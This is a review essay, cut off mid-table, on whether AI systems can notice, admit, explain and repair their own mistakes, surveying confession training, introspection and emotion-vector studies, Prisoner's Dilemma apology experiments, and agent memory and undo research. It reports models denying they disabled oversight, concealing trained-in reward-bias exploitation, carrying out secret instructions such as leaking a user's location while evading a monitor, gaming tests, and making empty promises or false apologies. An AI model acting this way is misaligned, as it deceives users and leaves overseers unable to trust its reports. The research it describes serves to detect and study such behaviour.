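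In their introduction, Cimpeanu and colleagues follow the psychologist Michael Tomasello in writing that a guilty person judges her own earlier judgement. She thought the act was right at the time, and no longer does. She also takes the point of view of the people who condemn her. The reformers in their simulations do neither. They follow rules for when to defect and when to give up payoff, and then they cooperate, but they never thought that defecting was right.

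The models and prototypes support a more modest claim, that a number which rises after a mistake and limits what an agent does next can be useful. It can sustain cooperation among selfish players, disarm a robot whose attacks keep going wrong, or adapt a cleaning robot to the person it works for. An engineer can use guilt in this way without deciding whether machines feel anything. Pereira's work on counterfactuals suggests how to go further, because a robot that could work out that another route would have spared the cat would have a reason to reconsider its choice.

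None of these systems understands why the acts it counts as wrong are wrong. Harland and colleagues' robot treats an act as wrong if the user objects to it, regardless of what the act does to the cat. In one test in room B, the robot started with the cat as its only priority and never touched the cat's tail. It was then given the user who minded only about the table. The robot apologised for moving the table, made the table its top priority from then on, and ran over the cat's tail every time.

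## Whether language models can judge their own conduct

Unlike the cleaning robot, language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing about right and wrong, and most can explain why it is bad to run over a cat's tail. That doesn't mean they can tell when they have done something wrong themselves.

Suppose someone asks an AI travel assistant for the cheapest flight and it books a much more expensive one. The assistant might not notice the mistake, or it might notice but deny it when the customer asks. It might admit the mistake but give a false reason, such as that the cheaper flights had sold out. Or it might give the true reason but have no internal state that works like regret, so nothing inclines it to fix the booking. Noticing, admitting, explaining and regretting are separate abilities, and researchers have tested them in different ways.

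### Noticing the error

Models can usually tell when they have answered an easy question wrongly. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, asked versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 whether their previous answers to school-level questions were true. Accuracy was 99 per cent, but it fell to 72 per cent when the researchers had trained a model to give occasional false answers and hadn't trained it to admit them. (Guessing would score 50.)

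Li and colleagues also collected harder, expert-level questions that the model got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same wrong answer. They infer that on these questions the model believed its answers. A model can't find such an error by checking an answer against its own beliefs, so someone else has to point it out, and any apology the model then makes can only be as accurate as that person's complaint.

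A model can also discover a fault by rereading what it has written. If a user has tricked it into breaking its rules, its earlier replies may look odd enough to reveal the trick. People learn about their mistakes from receipts and old emails in a similar way. But anyone else who read the transcript could discover the same fault, and some faults don't show in a transcript. Jan Betley and others, whose work Li and colleagues discuss, found that models trained to write insecure code could describe the habit, with statements such as "The code I write is insecure."

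### Admitting it

Some models deny what they have done. In tests by Alexander Meinke and others, cited by Li and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 mostly denied having taken harmful actions, such as disabling oversight, and kept denying it when questioned further. Ordinary training may encourage this if it rewards a model for appearing to finish a task and the model would lose that reward by admitting that it cheated.

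Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to remove that incentive by training models to write a separate report, called a confession, after the main answer. According to *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026), the reward for an honest confession didn't depend on how the model had done on the task, and the trained models seldom left misbehaviour out of their confessions. In an essay quoted by Willison (2026), Joglekar and three co-workers compared the method to an "anonymous tip line". A model that cheated can earn a reward for reporting itself and still keep the reward it got by cheating. They hypothesised that this will teach models to confess as honestly as possible.

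This is almost the reverse of what Smith looks for in an offender, since he gives most weight to admissions that required a sacrifice. An admission that required none is no evidence of contrition, but it may be better evidence of what happened, because the model has less to gain by lying. A burglar who could keep the loot and be paid for confessing would probably confess freely, but would have no reason to stop burgling. A reward for honesty also can't get a model to admit an error it doesn't know it made.

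Li and colleagues tried a simpler method called self-report fine-tuning. They wrote 385 school-level questions and trained GPT-4.1 to answer each one correctly in one example and falsely in another. In both examples, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model learned to reply honestly. The 770 examples contained nothing about secret aims or serious wrongdoing.

They then tested the model on four much longer tasks. In each, it had an ordinary instruction and a secret one that it was told to keep confidential. In one task, it had to book flights for conference visitors, and the secret instruction was to use only American Airlines even though its flights cost far more. In another, it planned a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside email address. In the other two, it acted as a tutor that tried to obtain the user's email address or send a suspicious link.

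Afterwards the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective. They scored its answers with F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and falls if a model fails to confess or confesses falsely. GPT-4.1 without the extra training always denied having a hidden objective and scored 0. The trained version scored 0.98, and at most 1 per cent of the models without a hidden objective confessed to one. In longer questioning, the trained version revealed between 28 and 100 per cent of the details of the secret instruction, depending on the task, while the untrained model revealed none. When the researchers gave the trained version an innocent cover story to use, it revealed the same share of details in three of the four tasks.

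Admitting to secretly tracking someone is a large step from admitting to a wrong answer in a chemistry quiz, and the result is impressive. But the model admitted only to having been given a secret instruction, not to having carried it out. It reported the instruction whether or not it had managed to follow it, and its success rate at following it ranged from 45 to 100 per cent.

The model was also less forthcoming when asked about harm than about hidden objectives, transparency or following rules. Some of the secret aims, such as booking expensive flights, weren't obviously harmful, but Li and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback has also made models reluctant to describe themselves as "harmful" or "unsafe". That reluctance would matter a lot for apologies, which are supposed to tell the victim how she was harmed. A model that admits breaking a rule but avoids saying that anyone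 got hurt is like the offender in Smith's list who calls his act wrong only because it is illegal.

After learning to confess, the model still completed its secret tasks and escaped detection by a monitoring model about as often as before. Li and colleagues weren't trying to change its conduct, but the result shows that a model can learn to admit misconduct without behaving any better.

Some of the apparent honesty may also have been disobedience. The model could confess only by ignoring an order to keep quiet. After training, it followed operators' instructions over conflicting ones from users in 61 per cent of cases, down from 72 per cent. Li and colleagues think this probably contributed to the confessions but wasn't the main cause. They accept that a better test would use confessions that don't require disobedience.

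Two changes to the training bear on the model's sincerity. In one, the researchers put the false answers into the conversation and trained the model to disown them without training it to produce them. The model later revealed no details of its secret instructions in any task, so it seems to have needed practice in admitting its own mistakes. In the other, they trained a version on the expert-level questions that the model always got wrong. Most of the benefit vanished when this version learned to admit what was actually false, but most of it returned when the model learned to report what it apparently believed, even though this was mistaken. The model therefore seems to have learned a habit of saying what it takes to be true, which carried over from quizzes to secret aims.

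But the trained model can report misconduct it didn't commit. Li and colleagues also had ordinary GPT-4.1 carry out the tasks, then questioned the trained model about the transcripts. It gave fewer details and was easier to mislead with a cover story, but it still did far better than the untrained model. Although it answered in the first person, it was describing another model's acts, so its answers are closer to reports on someone else's conduct than to confessions.

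All of these secret aims were in the model's written instructions. A habit acquired in training could be harder to admit, because the model might be unable to describe it. Dietz and colleagues tested such a case, using a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 that other researchers had trained to exploit made-up biases in its reward system, such as a bias towards answers that mention a country's population in brackets. The model had also learned never to admit to exploiting these biases.

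Dietz and colleagues gave the model an "honest persona", a small set of extra weights that engineers can switch on after the model finishes its answer. The persona then marks the answer as a pass or a fail. In the table, a biased answer is one that exploits a made-up preference.

| Reviewer | Biased answers flagged | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The same model without the persona | 0% | 100% |
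| An ordinary Llama 3.3 | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The same model with the persona | 96.6% | 95.3% |

Because the preferences were fictional, the ordinary Llama could not have learned them and could use only the text of the answers. The gap between 46 and 97 per cent suggests that the persona drew on something inside the model that had learned the preferences. The researchers trained each version only once and reported the best of several wordings for the request, so the exact figures may slightly overstate the result, but the gap is too large for that to explain it.

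The persona is off while the model does its work, and the software deletes the persona's review before the conversation continues. Dietz and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the persona can't interfere with the model's normal performance. But the model therefore never receives its own confession. Repentance requires the same person to admit the wrong and to face the next temptation. In this system, one part admits the fault and another carries on with no record of the admission.

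Training can push in the opposite direction too, as in *AuditBench* (2026), where adversarial training made models less likely to confess to hidden behaviours.

### Giving the true reason

Gemini's reply about the surgeon blamed "a subconscious bias". This is weak evidence about what happened inside Gemini, because it is a plausible thing for a person to say and the training text must contain many people saying it. Dietz and colleagues describe research in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, mentioned hints only 25 per cent of the time when they had influenced its answers. Further training that rewarded good results didn't raise this above 28 per cent.

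To check whether an explanation is true, a researcher needs to know the real cause. Dietz and colleagues knew which preferences other researchers had trained into the model they studied. The model's honest persona sometimes named the right preference, and in one review it explained a detail by writing "my reward model favors responses that mention country populations".

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether a language model could notice a concept planted directly in its internal processing. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations, and particular patterns in them correspond to particular concepts. Lindsey recorded a model's activations while it read text in capital letters, then subtracted its activations for ordinary text. The difference gave him a pattern for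 something like shouting. He added this pattern to the model's activations, told the model that someone might be planting thoughts in it, and asked whether it noticed any.

After researchers planted a concept in Claude Opus 4.1, the model sometimes reported an unexpected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have guessed the answer. With the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the planted concept about 20 per cent of the time, and other models did worse. In 100 trials with nothing planted, none of the standard models claimed to have found anything.

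The 20 per cent success rate is more impressive than it sounds because there were no false alarms, and a model that was just playing along would also have reported thoughts that weren't there. The rate is still low for anyone who wants to rely on the reports. Even the successful reports contained a good deal that Lindsey couldn't verify. For instance, Opus 4.1 described the planted pattern as "overly intense", which may have been embellishment.

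Lindsey counts a model's statement about its internal state as introspection only if it meets four conditions. The statement must be accurate. It must also depend on the internal state, so that a different state would have led to a different statement. A model may fail this condition even when it correctly describes itself as a language model, because it may have simply learned to say so in training. The influence of the state on the statement must be internal, which excludes a model that draws conclusions from reading its own output. Finally, the model must have registered that it was in that state, rather than just producing whatever word was most active. Lindsey acknowledges that he tests this last condition only indirectly.

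Another of his experiments is closer to an apology. The researchers put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply, as if the model had written it, and then asked about it. The model said the word was an accident. They then repeated the test, but added the concept of bread to the model's activations from before the word appeared. This time the model said it had intended the word.

The model seems to have been checking something like a record of what it had been about to say. This check is a very simple form of the question people ask themselves after a mistake, "Did I mean to do that?" A machine that could answer that question reliably would have an important part of what it needs to judge its own fault, and its statement that something was an accident would be evidence that it was.

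The model did not choose the word in either version, so it was right to disown it the first time. The second time, it accepted the word because someone had altered the evidence it relied on, and it was mistaken even if it was sincere. A similar mistake might happen outside a laboratory, without any tampering. After a long conversation about baking, a model might take an accidental "bread" for a word it intended, because the concept was already active.

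A single word is also much simpler than the acts people want explained, such as a series of decisions that ended in a deleted file. Disowning the word depended most on a different part of the network than noticing a planted thought did, so a model may be good at one and poor at the other. When an AI system gives a reason for its own mistake, engineers therefore have some grounds for treating it as a lead, and should check it against the logs before anyone passes it on to the person harmed.

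Lindsey told the news site Transformer, in *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'*, that the ability "emerged without training". A 2026 follow-up by Uzay Macar, Li Yang and others tested models with public weights and again found modest detection rates with no false alarms. Models that had only learned to predict text lacked the ability. It appeared during the later training that turns them into assistants, so it did come from training, though developers didn't train for it on purpose. It was strongest when the model was acting as the assistant. The models in these experiments either dated from 2025 or earlier or had public weights, so a current commercial model could do better or worse.

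### A state that works like regret

Designers put guilt into the helicopter and the game players, but in language models researchers look for emotion-like states that nobody deliberately built. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues looked for such states in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026).

The researchers began with 171 words for emotions, including "guilty". For each word, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion. They averaged the model's activations over those stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed patterns that appeared in neutral text. This left one pattern, or vector, for each emotion.

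The vector for guilt makes words such as "conscience", "shame" and "blamed" more likely in the model's output and "calm" less likely. The researchers also tried it on messages that didn't name an emotion. In one, a user had missed his mother's birthday, and she then found out that he had been at a party. The vectors generally matched the emotion each message was meant to evoke, and the researchers checked that they responded to meaning as well as to particular words. For example, when the researchers changed only the dose in a message about taking Tylenol, the strength of the emotion vectors changed too.

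To test whether the vectors affect what the model does, Sofroniew and colleagues gave it pairs of activities from a set of 64 and asked which it preferred. They ranked the activities with Elo scores, the system used for chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583. They then strengthened an emotion vector while the model read about half of the activities. Strengthening "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by an average of 212 points, and strengthening "hostile" lowered them by an average of 303. They report that emotion vectors also affect how often the model blackmails people, flatters them or games its tests.

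So these states affect the model's behaviour, which nobody could conclude from a chatbot's apology alone. Sofroniew and colleagues call them functional emotions, but stress that the states may work quite differently from human emotions and don't imply that the model feels anything.

It is much less clear whether any of this amounts to something like regret. In the birthday example, the user is the guilty one. The vector represents anyone's guilt, and the researchers found that the vectors don't by themselves track how any particular character feels, including Claude. They compare the model to an author and Claude to a character it writes about. An author has to understand guilt to write about a guilty character, but doesn't need to have done anything wrong.

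The researchers also did not find a lasting emotional state in Claude's activity. The model can keep track of a character's emotions by looking back at earlier parts of a conversation, but it can't reconstruct them once that text is gone. Remorse usually stays with people. It comes back when they meet the victim, and may keep them from doing the same thing a year later.

A better test for something like regret would begin with a real mistake by the model. Researchers would check whether the guilt vector became stronger when the model discovered the mistake, and whether it increased more for worse mistakes. Then they would weaken the vector and see whether the model became less inclined to repair the harm. The preference experiment used the same kind of intervention, which shows that such a test is feasible. Even a positive result would not show whether the model was concerned for the person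 it had harmed or only for its own record.

*The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (October 2026) uses a similar method on another model. It classes an emotion vector as functional if adding it to the model's activations changes behaviour. This definition is sensible for engineering but weak for studying remorse, because a vector for hunger could also meet it.

### The confession proposal

Christopher Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who leads its work on what goes on inside models, co-authored the emotion research. At the Vatican in May 2026, he said that his team kept finding internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", a list that doesn't include guilt. He added that he didn't know what the findings meant.

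Anthropic has also consulted dozens of religious scholars about how to train Claude to behave well. It has said publicly that it wants Claude to be "a genuinely good, wise and virtuous agent", as quoted in The New York Times' *Anthropic Wants Claude to Be Moral. Is Religion Really the Answer?* Berkowitz (2026), in *OpenAI's Altman*, cites a later New York Times report that Olah at one point considered whether models could take part in something like Catholic confession, both to shape their future behaviour and to get them to admit mistakes. The Catholic Herald's *Anthropic co-founder nearly pulled out of Magnifica Humanitas launch* adds that he was interested in how imitating the sacrament might affect the way a model understands itself. Both articles describe an idea he was considering, not a method Anthropic has tested.

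In the Catholic rite, the penitent has to tell the priest their sins, be sorry, resolve not to sin again and carry out a penance. OpenAI's confessions involve only the telling, while Olah's idea seems to be aimed at the resolve. It might work as a training method because, if a model's behaviour depends partly on the character it has learned to play, examples in which that character admits a fault and acts differently afterwards might change the behaviour. But the model that Li and colleagues trained confessed far more than before and misbehaved just as often, so a model could easily learn to confess without learning to behave better. It would help to apply Maimonides's test by giving the model the same opportunity to misbehave again and seeing what it does.

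On 3 October 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to Anthropic's wider effort. Berkowitz quotes him as saying he was "very uncomfortable" with people who "ascribe religious force or a surrender of human judgment to AI models", which he called a safety issue. Jon Barron of Google DeepMind complained about researchers who try to raise the moral standing of pieces of software. NDTV's *OpenAI Vs Anthropic* reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has warned that treating AI as if it had feelings could be dangerous.

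None of these objections is specifically about confession, and not all of them count against it. A model can review its mistakes in a training exercise without anyone assuming that it has feelings or a soul, and Altman's own company calls one such exercise "confession". His worry about surrendering human judgement is stronger. A model that has been through a ritual of repentance may seem more trustworthy than its record justifies, and people might check it less.

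Some critics also argue, according to the later New York Times report republished by The Indian Express, that treating models as independent entities ignores the responsibility of the people who build them, and conveniently relieves company leaders of guilt when their products do harm. Olah's uncertainty about whether models are conscious doesn't answer this criticism, because the builders would be responsible either way.

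## Whether language models act on their apologies

*From Apology to Action* describes an experiment in which a language model could apologise to another player and then had to decide how to treat that player. This is closer to ordinary life than the experiment by Li and colleagues, who trained a model to confess but didn't ask it to apologise. Their model also had no further dealings with anyone it had wronged.

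### Saying sorry before the next move

The game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, scored in penalties, so lower numbers are better. In the standard version, each player gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets 10. Two other versions had higher penalties for some outcomes.

Each pair was two copies of the same model, either Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Mistral Large 3. The researchers told the copies what they had done in a first round that never took place, and each copy decided whether to apologise. It could write up to 30 words, and it chose a reason from a list that included remorse, politeness and repairing trust. The copies saw each other's messages and reasons before choosing whether to cooperate or defect. In most trials the researchers also described an invented earlier round. They ran every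 condition ten times and collected 8,640 records, each covering one pair.

The researchers put all four models in exactly the same position by telling them what they had chosen, as in "You chose Option A", though the models hadn't yet chosen anything. The experiment can therefore show how models respond when told what they did, but not whether they would notice a wrong they had actually committed.

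GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had defected and rarely otherwise, which is roughly the calibration Magnus and colleagues hoped for. Mistral also apologised almost every time it had cooperated and its opponent had defected. Claude sometimes apologised even when both players had cooperated, but only in the version where each player lost 5 by cooperating. Those apologies may be closer to the regret of Bovens's blameless doctor than to an admission of fault.

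In the table, a player exploits its opponent if it defects while the opponent cooperates. The first column of figures comes from the trials with an earlier round.

| Model | Apologies after exploiting, minus apologies after being the one exploited | Cooperated after apologising for exploiting | Opponent cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 points | 73% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95 points | 96% | 66% |
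| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97 points | 99% | 46% |
| Mistral Large 3 | −11 points | 48% | 21% |

Claude's 73 per cent is the most informative of these figures because Claude didn't always apologise. When it had exploited its opponent and not apologised, it cooperated only 41 per cent of the time. After both players had defected, it cooperated 79 per cent of the time if it had apologised and 51 per cent if it hadn't. GPT-5.5 and Gemini cooperated even more reliably, but they apologised so consistently after defecting that there are almost no cases without an apology for comparison.

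In some situations, Mistral was less likely to cooperate after apologising. When both players had defected, it cooperated 49 per cent of the time if it had apologised and 94 per cent if it hadn't. In all 30 trials where one copy of Mistral had exploited the other and neither had information about an earlier round, both copies apologised and then defected.

These results don't show that apologising changes what a model does next, because the models chose when to apologise. Whatever led Claude to apologise may also have led it to cooperate. An apology that reliably predicted cooperation would still be useful to the other player, even if it didn't cause the cooperation. When Claude had defected, its apology was a fairly good sign that it would cooperate. When its opponent had exploited it, Claude cooperated less often if it apologised (48 per cent of cases) than if it didn't (68 per cent).

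Claude's apologies also depended on who had apologised before. After exploiting its opponent, it apologised about 70 per cent of the time if both players had apologised in the earlier round, but only 23 per cent if only Claude had. This looks a little like the conditional guilt in Pereira and colleagues' model, where an agent repents only if its partner does.

The reasons the models gave were a poor guide to whether cooperation would follow. When Claude had exploited its opponent and said it wanted to repair trust, both players cooperated next about 74 per cent of the time, compared with about 23 per cent when Mistral did the same.

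Some of the mismatch between what the models said and how they played may come from confusion over labels. The prompts called defecting "Option A" and cooperating "Option B", and in one exchange both copies of Claude proposed to cooperate by playing Option A. Both then played Option A, so they defected even though they did what they had proposed. In another exchange, Claude proposed that both play Option B, then defected while its opponent cooperated. The second case looks much more like a broken promise, but anyone who counted only the moves would treat both as apologies followed by defection.

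Mistral used the same sentence, "I regret my choice and aim to rebuild trust for future cooperation", both after exploiting its opponent and after its opponent had exploited it. In the second situation, its choice had been to cooperate. It then defected in all 30 trials of that kind in the study's second experiment, so it acted on its regret if the sentence is taken literally.

### Paying as well as apologising

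In that second experiment, a player who apologised could also take over part of its opponent's penalty. Suppose one player has exploited the other, so the offender's penalty is 0 and its opponent's is 10. If the offender takes over 3, the penalties become 3 and 7. If it takes over 5, they become 5 each.

Equal penalties don't necessarily repair the harm. In the standard version, the victim would have had a penalty of only 2 if both players had cooperated. To reduce the victim's penalty to 2, the offender would have to transfer 8 of it to itself, ending up with a penalty of 8. In the version where mutual cooperation gives each player a penalty of 5, a transfer of 5 is enough. Across all versions, the average transfers were between 3.5 and 5.

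| Model | Paid after exploiting | Average transfer | Then cooperated | Opponent then cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 5 of 14 | 6 of 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 29 of 29 | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 18 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

No model paid when it had cooperated, so payments were a better sign of fault than apologies were. But payment did not reliably predict cooperation afterwards. Both copies of Claude went on to cooperate in 3 of the 14 trials where the offender paid and in 9 of the 16 where it only apologised.

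Gemini's results give the best hint that paying might matter to the victim. In the 22 trials where Gemini apologised for exploiting its opponent but paid nothing, Gemini always cooperated, but its opponent cooperated only 4 times. Its opponent cooperated all eight times Gemini paid. The evidence is weak because there were so few payments and Gemini chose when to make them.

Mistral also took on an average of 2 from its opponent after both players had defected. The opponent was another copy of Mistral in the same position, so the transfers would often have cancelled out. If each player starts with 6 and takes on 2 of the other's, both still have 6. In 21 of those 30 trials, both then defected again.

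A costly apology involves a real loss, and these payments probably didn't. The new penalties appeared in the prompt for the next move but didn't count towards any later score. Rosenstock's question about what would be a verifiable cost for an AI system remains open.

The study also doesn't show how a model would treat anyone other than its own copy. A person or a different model might react quite differently to the same apology. Because each trial ended with the next move, even GPT-5.5's record shows only that it cooperated once after apologising. Smith would want to see the offender resist similar temptations many times.

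### Apologising and repeating the answer

Most people who get an apology from a chatbot have told it that it is wrong. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied how models respond to such challenges. They asked 14 models questions about health, law, history and other subjects, then challenged each answer with a prepared remark such as "I don't think that's quite right" or "That's completely false." They collected 32,340 replies from 2,310 scenarios.

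An explicit apology appeared in 32.7 per cent of the replies. Of those replies, 58.7 per cent still maintained the original claim, compared with 68.1 per cent of the replies without an apology. Models that apologised were therefore only slightly more likely to have changed their answer. When told that its date for the fall of the Berlin Wall was wrong, one model replied, "You are right! The Berlin Wall fell in 1989. My apologies for the error."

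The date was correct, and the model was right to keep it. Alnasser and colleagues estimate that about 96 per cent of the original answers to factual questions were correct, and the challenges gave no evidence against them. In these cases the apology is the mistake, because a user may think that the model has checked its answer and found an error, when it has done neither. A better reply would repeat the date and say where to look it up.

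Pressure seems to strongly affect whether models apologise. They apologised after 22.5 per cent of mild challenges and 42.4 per cent of strong ones, although the strong challenges contained no better arguments. Models also varied widely in whether they kept their claim when they apologised. Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral 7B and Grok 4.1 kept it in more than 85 per cent of the replies in which they apologised, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small open models dropped it more often than not.

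The percentages are approximate because they rely on another language model's labels for the replies. Those labels matched a human expert's 97 per cent of the time for apologies, but only 71 per cent of the time for whether the model being tested had kept, softened, dropped or replaced its claim. Most of the disagreements were over how much the model had revised its claim.

A model should stand by its answer only when the answer is right. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) reports that a GPT model kept more than 70 per cent of its wrong answers when users questioned them. To respond well to a complaint, a model first has to find out whether the complaint is justified.

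### A wrong the machine can remember

Making amends usually takes longer than one reply. A machine would need to remember the wrong after the conversation ended, change its behaviour permanently, and have both the authority to repair the damage and something to give the victim. The victim would also need a way to check what the machine had done.

The most basic requirement for acting on an apology is memory. Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, asked six chatbots to write messages in which an abuser justifies acts such as tracking or threatening a woman. ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused most of the requests, and the other four refused almost none. When a chatbot complied, the researchers told it that its reply was harmful, and it acknowledged the harm. They then made the same requests in new conversations, on the same day and a week later.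 Between 96 and 100 per cent of the requests that had worked the first time worked again.

This is close to Maimonides's test, and the chatbots failed it. But they didn't exactly break a resolution, because the new conversations contained nothing from the old ones. Lyu and colleagues point out that criticism within a conversation doesn't change a commercial model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. Under these conditions, a chatbot that admits a fault can act on the admission only within the same conversation.

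Chatbots sometimes make promises they have no means of keeping, such as "I'll remember next time" from a chatbot with no memory. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models 293 requests that called for some later action, such as a reminder to pay the rent. When four fairly small open models had no tools and no information about their own limits, 45.9 per cent of their replies made an empty promise or claimed an action the model hadn't taken. The figure for GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, was 4.4 per cent, though that model also judged the replies.

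The requests weren't complaints, but "I won't make that mistake again" is the same kind of promise. A company can check in advance whether its chatbot could keep that promise, because the answer depends on how the company has set the chatbot up. Tang and colleagues found that a few plain sentences about what the system couldn't do nearly halved the smaller models' failures where no tool could help, but made no difference where a scheduling tool was available. Every model, including GPT-6.1 Sol, sometimes promised something it had the tools to do and then didn't use them. A chatbot with a memory feature that works may therefore promise to remember a correction and not save it.

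### A note or a changed model

There are two main ways to make a correction last. The software can store a note and show it to the model in later conversations, or the company can retrain the model so that its weights change.

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a debugging assistant that, without memory, spends Monday morning retrying the fix that crashed the build on Friday. A note takes little time or effort to write and could prevent this, but only if the model acts on it. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) found in pilot tests with the older GPT-4.1 mini that agents failed to use the right fact about half the time, even when it was in their context.

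A record of a mistake can even make a model more likely to repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines small models that repeat a command they have just seen fail. This can happen partly because the text of the failed command is still in the model's context, and the model tends to copy it. Explaining the error more clearly wouldn't prevent the copying, so the remedy is to remove the text or block the model from producing it. An apology could cause the same problem, because a good one describes the wrong in detail.

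The agent may also draw the wrong lesson. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe how a mistaken rule can return after it is deleted, because the agent infers it again from records of actions it took while following the rule. They compared agents that stored their lessons with agents that kept only records of what had happened and worked out new guidance for each task. The agents that kept only records did better in all four comparisons. On simulated household tasks, Llama 4 Scout succeeded 54.7 per cent of the time when it kept only records and 26.7 per cent when it stored lessons. Qwen3-Coder-Next, a stronger model, succeeded 96.0 and 92.7 per cent of the time, respectively.

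Stored rules can work well in other settings. In *Decision Context*, Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026) describe a system that turns corrections, many of them from users, into short instructions and shows each one to the agent when it applies. Agents complied 95 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent when the software just retrieved stored notes. The researchers tested their own system on their own set of 71 scenarios, so others need to confirm the result. Still, a rule from the person affected by the mistake would plausibly be more reliable than one the agent guessed.

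A father who keeps forgetting to collect his daughter from school, then sets an alarm and is never late again, has reformed in the way that matters to her. An AI system that behaves well only because of a stored note can reform in the same sense, though a sceptic might say it hasn't reformed at all. The bigger weakness of a note is that it may protect too few people. If a system gives a patient the wrong dose and stores a correction in her file, the correction protects only her. Retraining could protect every patient, but the company has to decide on it and carry it out, perhaps months after the system apologised, so the reform would be more the company's work than the system's.

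### Putting things back

When an AI agent has deleted a file or sent a payment, better behaviour in future doesn't repair the damage. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context (the text it is working from) from the state of the world. Software can always return the context to an earlier point, but it can only partly undo the agent's effects on the world.

If an agent undid a mistake by returning everything to an earlier point, it would also erase its record of what it did wrong. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes software that restores the agent's context and working files but keeps a separate memory of the failed attempt. This is roughly what amends require, since it removes the damage while preserving the agent's knowledge of it. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), undoing is the rarest of the abilities it examined, and undoing effects outside the agent's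 workspace, such as a payment, is rarer still.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions by how far anyone can reverse them. An action is restorable if the software has saved what was there before, the agent already has permission to put it back, and no outsider has seen or used the changed version. Editing a private document may meet all three conditions, but sending a medical record to the wrong person never does. Other actions are compensable, meaning a further step leads to an acceptable result at a limited cost. The rest are either hard to recover from or irreversible.

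They suggest that an agent may take restorable actions and report them afterwards, but should ask before taking compensable ones unless somebody has approved a budget in advance. The same arrangement would suit amends. A customer-service agent with authority to refund up to $200 could have repaid the Copilot user's $130 immediately, whereas Copilot could only offer a better answer.

An agent that is allowed to undo its mistakes can do new harm in the process. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file, then had someone else add to it before the agent's edit was undone. Restoring the saved copy erased the other person's work in every test. A more careful method removed only the agent's change when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file for a human to sort out when they were on the same line. An agent that rushes to make amends to one person can easily wrong another,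 so it should find out what has happened since its mistake and ask the people affected what they want.

### Something to give and a way to check

Some harm cannot be undone. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that injures someone through a robot it controls, and suggests that preventing such acts or compensating for them may be more appropriate than trying to undo them. It also warns that users may monitor their agents less carefully if the agents' actions become easy to undo.

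When amends are meant to repair harm, it makes little difference whose money is used. A victim can pay a hospital bill with the company's cheque. But an AI system that spends its maker's money gives up nothing, so the payment isn't a sacrifice like that of Smith's poor prisoner. Extra work isn't much of a sacrifice for the system either. A builder who comes back on Sunday to fix a leaking roof loses his Sunday, while an agent that redoes a botched report uses computing time that the company or the customer pays for. A system with a fixed budget for its own projects might come closer to making a sacrifice, since paying a victim would leave it less able to do what it was working towards. Even that loss would be small if the company topped the budget up every month.

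The victim also needs evidence that the system has made the repair. A statement such as "I've restored your file" may be false, like the claims that Tang and colleagues counted, but she can open the file to check, just as she can check her bank account for a refund. If the agent changed something she can't inspect, the company could show her the log of the agent's actions and whether the repair destroyed anyone else's work.

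A promise to behave differently is harder to check, though in one respect a machine's promise should be easier to check than a person's. Engineers can use copies to recreate the situation in which an agent deleted the wrong files and run the agent through it a hundred times, whereas a judge can't send an offender back to the night of the assault to see whether she would now walk away. The engineers can run the test with and without the note, and repeat it after the next update. If the person whose files were deleted doesn't trust the company to test its own agent, somebody independent should run the test and send her the results.

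## How people respond when machines apologise

Most people who get an apology from a machine have no test results to go on, so they have to judge it by its wording and their impression of the machine. In one of the earliest experiments on how people do this, Lee, Kiesler and colleagues asked 317 people about a robot that brought someone the wrong drink (*Gracefully Mitigating Breakdowns in Robotic Services*, 2010).

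### The wrong drink

Participants watched a 30-second video of one of two robots, then read an illustrated story. Chris, who has recently injured a knee, asks the robot for a Coke, and it brings a Sprite. In one version, the robot answers Chris's complaint with just "OK". In three others, it explains that it thought the can was Coke, then either apologises, lets Chris have the drink for free, or lets Chris choose between having it go back to try again and showing it a picture of a Coke. A control group read about a robot that brought the right drink.

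The table gives the average ratings out of 5. Participants estimated the first two from Chris's point of view. (The figures for the right drink come from a separate analysis, so comparisons with them are approximate.)

| Rating | Right drink | "OK" | Apology | Free drink | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
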